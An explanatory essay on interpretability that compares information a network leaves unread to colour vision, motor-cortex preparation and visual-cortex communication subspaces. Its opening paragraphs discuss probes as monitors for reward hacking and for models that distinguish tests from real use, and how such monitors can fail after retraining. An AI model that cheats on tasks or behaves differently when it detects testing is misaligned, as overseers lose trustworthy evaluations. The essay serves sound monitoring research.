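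Simple probes can be useful monitors too. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). The probes use an internal signal that accompanies the cheating. A monitor only needs that signal to be reliable, whether or not it helps to cause the cheating, so the information view suits this purpose well. The baseline matters less here than it does for claims about the model's abilities, since a developer may be happy to use a probe that computes part of the answer itself. But the baseline still shows whether a simpler monitor that reads only the text would do as well.

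Shone and Dunlap tested monitors that need no labelled examples. They chose individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward blocks, by the text that activates them and their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A monitor with no training of its own has less opportunity to learn the task from labels, so its success is better evidence about what the model itself distinguishes.

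To explain an incident, investigators need more than a signal that accompanies it. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and on what drove its decisions. A probe might show that a model's hidden states distinguish tests from real use, but if nothing in the model reads that signal, it can't explain why the model behaved differently. To support such an explanation, investigators would have to change the signal and find that the behaviour changes as expected, which is the test the use view requires.

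Basing a monitor on an unread signal is also risky. If later layers do not depend on the signal, further training can alter or erase it without making the model worse at its tasks, so the usual performance tests would not detect the change. Developers would have to retest the probe on newly labelled examples whenever they retrained the model.

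## Where the comparison with colour vision fails

In the comparison, a cone class stands for decodable information, an opponent channel for a readout, and the ability to tell two lights apart for a capability. Each pairing fails in some respect. Some of these failures only make colour vision a less exact illustration of what happens in a network, but others mean that a conclusion sound for the eye would be wrong for the network.

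### New information and reworked information

A fourth cone class adds information about light, whereas a hidden layer cannot add information about the network's input. Two lights that excite the S, M and L cones equally can excite the fourth class, L', differently, and no processing of the S, M and L signals can recover that difference. By the data-processing inequality, a hidden layer holds no more information about a target than the input does. At best, it puts that information into a form that is easier to extract.

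An ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence of unused information in a network than in an eye. If a disease destroyed a woman's L' cones, nothing else in her visual system could replace their signal. But if researchers erase a digit from one hidden state, later layers may compute it again from other positions in the prompt.

A network also draws on knowledge stored in its weights, which has no counterpart in a cone. To say which company makes the PlayStation, the model has to combine the question with something it learned in training, because the question doesn't contain the answer, Sony. The need for stored knowledge is even clearer when the question is whether a sentence was in a model's training data. The same sentence may have been in one model's data and not another's, so nobody can tell from the sentence alone.

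*From Representation to Readout* (2026) looks for signs of unread information in hidden states. At each layer, it measures how much better a linear probe predicts its target than a baseline with no access to the hidden state. It then repeats the measurement with the model's own final matrix instead of the probe, and subtracts the second result from the first. A positive difference means that the layer contains information the matrix does not yet express. This is also an unread signal, but it comes partly from the model's memory. Colour vision is therefore a better comparison for sums and pictures, where the input determines the answer, than for facts.

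### Looking for a network's receptor

A receptor is where information enters a system, and later stages cannot recover what it misses. In a language model, the tokens of the prompt fill that role. A digit that a probe finds in layer 20 therefore corresponds to a signal deep in the brain, not to one in a cone. The equivalent finding in colour vision would be activity in a woman's visual cortex that differs between two lights she cannot tell apart.

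In a model that answers questions about images, the image encoder is a better candidate for the role of the cones. The language model's only information about the image is the encoder's output, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder has dropped. Engineers can also attach different encoders to the same language model, as Fu and colleagues did, which is a little like giving a monkey a new cone pigment. But a cone only counts photons, whereas an encoder is a large network that has already done much of the object recognition.

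A middle layer can also be compared to the receptors in the eye, because everything that later layers compute about a prompt depends on that layer's hidden states at all positions taken together. The comparison is weaker for a single hidden state, because later layers can use attention to get the same information from another position.

Which part counts as the receptor therefore depends on which readout we mean. The same is true of vision, because the cortex gets all its information about colour from the retina's channels. This makes the illustration less tidy but doesn't undermine the experiments, which already specify the layer and position they examine.

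### Why signals need comparing

The visual system has to compare cones because a change in wavelength and a change in intensity can have the same effect on a single cone. A network may not need a comparison to read a direction in a hidden state. In the earlier example of subjects and verbs, one number was 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, so a later layer could use it on its own. If a network doesn't use such a number, the later weights on it may be too small, or another signal may outweigh it.

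Comparison does matter at the output, for a different reason. The softmax function depends only on differences between scores, so a choice between two words depends on the difference between their columns in the final matrix. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that choose among four answers about the emotion in a recording. If h is the final hidden state and w₁ to w₄ are the columns for the four options, the relative scores are

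h·(w₁ − w₄), h·(w₂ − w₄) and h·(w₃ − w₄)

A change in h that is perpendicular to all three differences cannot directly affect the choice. The paper compares how well probes decode emotion from these three directions and from sets of three random directions outside them. If the outside directions also carry information about emotion, that information cannot directly affect the final choice.

A network comes closest to an eye with three channels when it uses a softmax to choose among four options. Its output then depends only on three independent differences between the four scores, just as models of animal vision usually assume that N receptor classes feed N − 1 opponent channels. However, the eye also has a luminance channel for the sum of its cone signals, whereas the softmax ignores anything that raises all the scores equally. All this means that a missing comparison between signals, which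 explains weak tetrachromacy, will often be the wrong explanation for a network's failure, but it doesn't change whether unread information counts as a capability.

### A bottleneck that changes with the text

Three channels cannot preserve every difference between lights that four cone classes detect. This counting argument does not apply to a network's final matrix, which typically turns a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of word scores. Almost any change in the hidden state changes some scores relative to others. This is why *What do your logits know?* could recover an object's colour from the scores of words the model would not print. The information is lost only when the model picks one word or someone considers only a few of the scores.

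Inside the network, too, later layers rarely ignore a direction completely. A weight matrix A completely ignores a direction v if Av = 0, but *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) points out that exact zeros are fragile in learned matrices. It therefore counts a direction as ignored when the matrix's response to it falls below a chosen threshold.

The paper uses this measure to explain massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the hidden state. It attributes them to networks writing into coordinates that later parts hardly read. In one Llama model, the largest value was about 3,920. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a signal matters. Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide, because a later part with a weight of only 0.001 on that value would still receive 3.9, more than it would get from a weight of 1 on a signal of 2.

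Shafran and Geva found that the directions a network responds to also depend on the text. A new prompt can make the network respond to quite different directions, whereas a new background mostly raises or lowers the sensitivity of a few cone classes in the eye. A red background can upset a weak tetrachromat's matches in this way.

This failure affects what we can conclude. Under fixed viewing conditions, saying that no channel in an eye carries a particular difference can be a complete description, but the claim that a network doesn't read a direction is incomplete unless we know which texts the researchers used and how small an effect they were willing to ignore.

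### What a finite set of tests can show

Colour matching can measure the dimension of a person's colour vision with fairly few tests, because matches add. Suppose an observer matches a pure light every 10 nm from 400 to 700 nm, 31 matches in all. Any other light is very nearly a mixture of those 31, so its match is the corresponding sum of their settings. If three primaries are enough for all 31, they are enough for every light, as long as the eye's adaptation doesn't change.

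Prompts do not add in this way, and a model's response to one prompt generally does not follow from its responses to others. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and a model might use a signal only after a phrase that no researcher has tried. So testing a finite set of prompts can show that a network uses a signal, but not that it never does.

Researchers can examine a network's weights as well as its behaviour. If every part that could read a direction had a weight of exactly zero on it, no prompt could make that direction affect the output. But exact zeros are fragile, so researchers will seldom find this proof in a trained network.

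A test can also find nothing because of its own limits. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for finding reportable concepts, to models including some that run the same layers repeatedly. It separates three reasons why a test might find nothing: the model can't do the task, the lens decodes too little of the content, or the lens can't detect that kind of content. For example, the lens could read at most 2.4 words at once from any of three models, compared with about 25 in the original study. The models with fewer parameters scored higher, so the paper attributes the low count to the lens rather than to the models' memory.

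In another test, a concept that the models were supposed to recall scored no better than unrelated ones. The lens could not distinguish an absent concept from one that was present but unused, which is the distinction at issue here. Negative results about networks therefore call for more caution than a colour match does.

### Attaching a reader

Suppose a device recorded from a weak tetrachromat's cones, computed L' − (M + L)/2, and vibrated against her wrist whenever the result was below zero. The result is 0 for light A in the earlier table and −3 for light B. The device would vibrate only for B, so she could tell apart two lights that look identical to her.

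The woman and the device together can distinguish the lights. Whether she has the ability herself depends on how we define capability. The device would not make the lights look different to her, at least at first, and someone with ordinary cones could do just as well with an instrument that measured the spectrum directly. The woman's success is evidence about her cones only because her device gets all its information from them. A probe needs a baseline for the same reason.

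Attaching a reader to a network is much easier than attaching one to a visual system. A researcher can add a probe permanently, retrain a copy and keep the original for comparison, or use a readout from another stage of training. When He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's final matrix from the end of training to its hidden states from step 1,000, accuracy on a verb test rose from 80 to 92.5 per cent, though this gain depended on how the two checkpoints' coordinates lined up.

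Researchers can copy a neural network and retrain the copy, which they can't do with a woman who has four types of cone. This makes the question easier to answer for a network, because they can measure how much work it takes to turn unread information into an ability. The question also has more practical importance for networks, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to add a component that reads the information.

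### Signals that are pooled rather than unread

Under the original comparison, changing a signal that nothing reads should not affect behaviour, whether the signal is in a cone or a hidden state. L' cones do not fit this prediction. If L' rises from 18 to 20 for light B in the earlier table, the luminance channel rises from 60 to 62, and the woman may see a brighter light. Only the combination of cone responses that her channels cancel goes unread.

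The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose *a* is 1 when a picture contains a sphere and 0 otherwise, *b* does the same for a cube, and later layers respond only to *a* + *b*, the number of these two kinds of object present. If the picture contains only a sphere, ablating *a* changes the output, so the output depends on *a*. But the later layers cannot distinguish a sphere alone from a cube alone, because *a* + *b* is 1 in both cases.

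Information that nothing reads at all may be fairly rare. More often, a readout responds to a signal but loses some of the distinctions it carries. This is the most serious correction to the comparison, because anyone claiming that information is used or unused then has to specify which distinction they mean. Two lines of brain research study patterns of activity across many cells, and those patterns fit this description better than a single cone class does.

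### Preparing a movement without making it

When a monkey prepares to reach, neurons in its motor cortex change their activity well before its arm moves. Some of these neurons help drive the muscles, yet the muscles stay still. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposed that the changes cancel out.

A simple example is a muscle that responds to the sum of two neurons' activity. At rest both neurons are at 10, so the sum is 20. During preparation for a movement, one rises to 13 and the other falls to 7, which leaves the sum at 20. To move the arm, both rise to 15 and the sum becomes 30. The preparatory change is easy to detect in either neuron, but the muscle cannot respond to it. Kaufman and colleagues call such patterns output-null, and they call patterns that do affect the muscles output-potent.

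In their experiment, a monkey saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching towards it along a straight or curved path. Lebedev (2017) explains in a commentary on the study, *Cortical activity in the null space*, that the researchers first found the weights that best predicted muscle activity from neural activity during the reach. They then applied those weights to the waiting period. The predicted muscle activity was very small, because most of the preparatory activity lay in patterns that the weights cancelled. They also found evidence of the same arrangement between a premotor area and the primary motor cortex, to which it sends signals. This largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in the primary motor cortex than in the premotor area.

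Once the eye's channels have lost a difference between two lights, later stages cannot recover it. Preparatory activity in motor cortex, however, seems to shape the movement that follows. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* found that a similar preparatory pattern came before reaches in a given direction whether the monkey moved on a cue, in its own time or almost automatically. In the almost automatic reaches, the pattern came only a few tens of milliseconds before the activity that accompanies movement. The 2024 review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* describes output-null activity as essential to the computation even though it doesn't drive the muscles directly.

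Language models can also hold information that they use only later. A hidden state in the middle of a question may not affect the model's prediction of the next word, but attention can carry its contents forward to the position where the model answers. A researcher who measured only the effect on the next word would wrongly conclude that nothing reads this information.

Lebedev objects that weights that predict muscle activity from neural activity need not correspond to real connections, because both kinds of activity could depend on a common input. The same objection applies to probes. The monkeys also had to look at the centre of the screen while they waited and could look elsewhere once they moved, so part of the change in activity may reflect gaze or attention. In earlier experiments without this restriction, Georgopoulos and colleagues found that a similar weighted sum of neural activity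 during the delay already pointed in the direction of the coming movement, so at least some of that activity was not output-null.

Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found evidence for another mechanism in a part of monkey cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the later eye movement, which counts against cancellation in that area. Darlington and Lisberger propose that the area controls gain, meaning how strongly the eyes respond to motion. If the eye movement is gain multiplied by target motion, doubling the gain has no effect while the target is still but doubles the response once it moves.

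Attention in a neural network multiplies information from other positions by a weight, so the signal that sets the weight could similarly have no visible effect until there is something to multiply. The cone comparison leaves out this possibility because it involves only fixed sums and differences.

### Activity that stays within one brain area

The other comparison comes from the visual cortex. V1 is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and it sends much of its output to the neighbouring area V2. In 2019, João Semedo and colleagues published evidence in *Neuron* that only some patterns of V1 activity are related to activity in V2. They called these patterns a communication subspace.

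Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recorded from V1 and V2 in three anaesthetised macaques while showing them moving stripes at eight orientations, 400 times each. The neurons' responses varied from one presentation to the next. The researchers subtracted the average response and tested whether the remaining fluctuations in V1 predicted those in V2. As a control, they used the same V1 neurons to predict the fluctuations in another group of V1 neurons, matched to the V2 group in number and firing rate.

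The predictions had the form

Y = XB

where X contains the activity of the first group, Y that of the group being predicted, and B the weights. The researchers then restricted B so that every prediction had to come from the same few weighted sums of V1 activity, and looked for the smallest number of sums that predicted about as well as the unrestricted version. This is reduced-rank regression. The table shows averages across the recordings.

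| | Predicting other V1 neurons | Predicting V2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fluctuations predicted | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Dimensions of the predicted group's own activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Weighted sums of V1 activity needed | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of that prediction left after removing the sums that predict V2 | 31% | 0% |

V1 predicted V2 about as well as it predicted other V1 neurons, but through fewer sums, even though V2's own activity had more dimensions than the V1 group's. The last row shows that some activity shared among V1 neurons predicted other V1 neurons but was unrelated to V2. Semedo calls such patterns private.

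In a simulation where only 5 per cent of the neurons had connections, prediction still needed about as many sums as when all of them did, so having few V1 neurons that connect to V2 does not seem to explain the result. Semedo could reproduce it only by giving the connections a low-dimensional pattern. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* has since described a model of the cortical circuit that produces a similar difference between V1 and V2.

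The largest fluctuations in V1 were not the best predictors of activity in V2. As with massive activations, a signal's size was a poor guide to whether another part of the system responded to it. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (Wu, 2025) provides measures of how closely the sums that predict another area line up with the main patterns of activity.

Other areas may read a private pattern that V2 does not. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, suggests in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that each area receiving signals from V1 might have its own subspace. Colour could then go to one area and movement to another, even if the same neurons carried both.

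*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares a transformer's running total to an addressable memory, because attention and feed-forward blocks can write to one part of it and read from another. Such a memory resembles a transformer more closely than the eye's channels do. A direction that one block doesn't read may be another's main input, so showing that information is unread requires checking every block that could read it.

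The communication subspace also changes somewhat with the stimulus, as a network's sensitive directions change with the text. When Semedo used the sums found with stripes at one orientation to predict responses to stripes at right angles, they kept roughly 75 per cent of their accuracy. But some V1 activity did not predict V2 at any of the eight orientations. After the researchers removed all the activity that did, the rest kept 18 per cent of the ability to predict other V1 neurons.

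These figures depend on how much the researchers recorded. With only 100 presentations of each orientation, the method found one sum on average for both groups, and the difference between V1 and V2 disappeared. More data might reveal further weak connections between the areas, so "private" here means the recordings showed no relationship. The experiment was also correlational, so activity in V1 might predict activity in V2 because V1 influences V2, because V2 influences V1, or because something else influences both.

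Later experiments have begun to separate these possibilities. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* (2022), Semedo, Jasper and colleagues found that V1 tended to lead V2 by a few milliseconds just after a stimulus appeared, while V2 tended to lead V1 after the stimulus had gone. The patterns most strongly correlated between the areas differed between the two periods. V1 may therefore receive signals from V2 through patterns that have little direct effect on what V1 sends back.

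Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested influence directly by briefly silencing one visual area in mice while recording from another. Each area affected the other, but which neurons were affected changed within a tenth of a second. The higher area's influence on the primary visual area (V1) changed even faster when the stimulus predicted a reward. Ablation is the equivalent of silencing in a neural network, and these results are a reason to repeat it at different moments and in different contexts.
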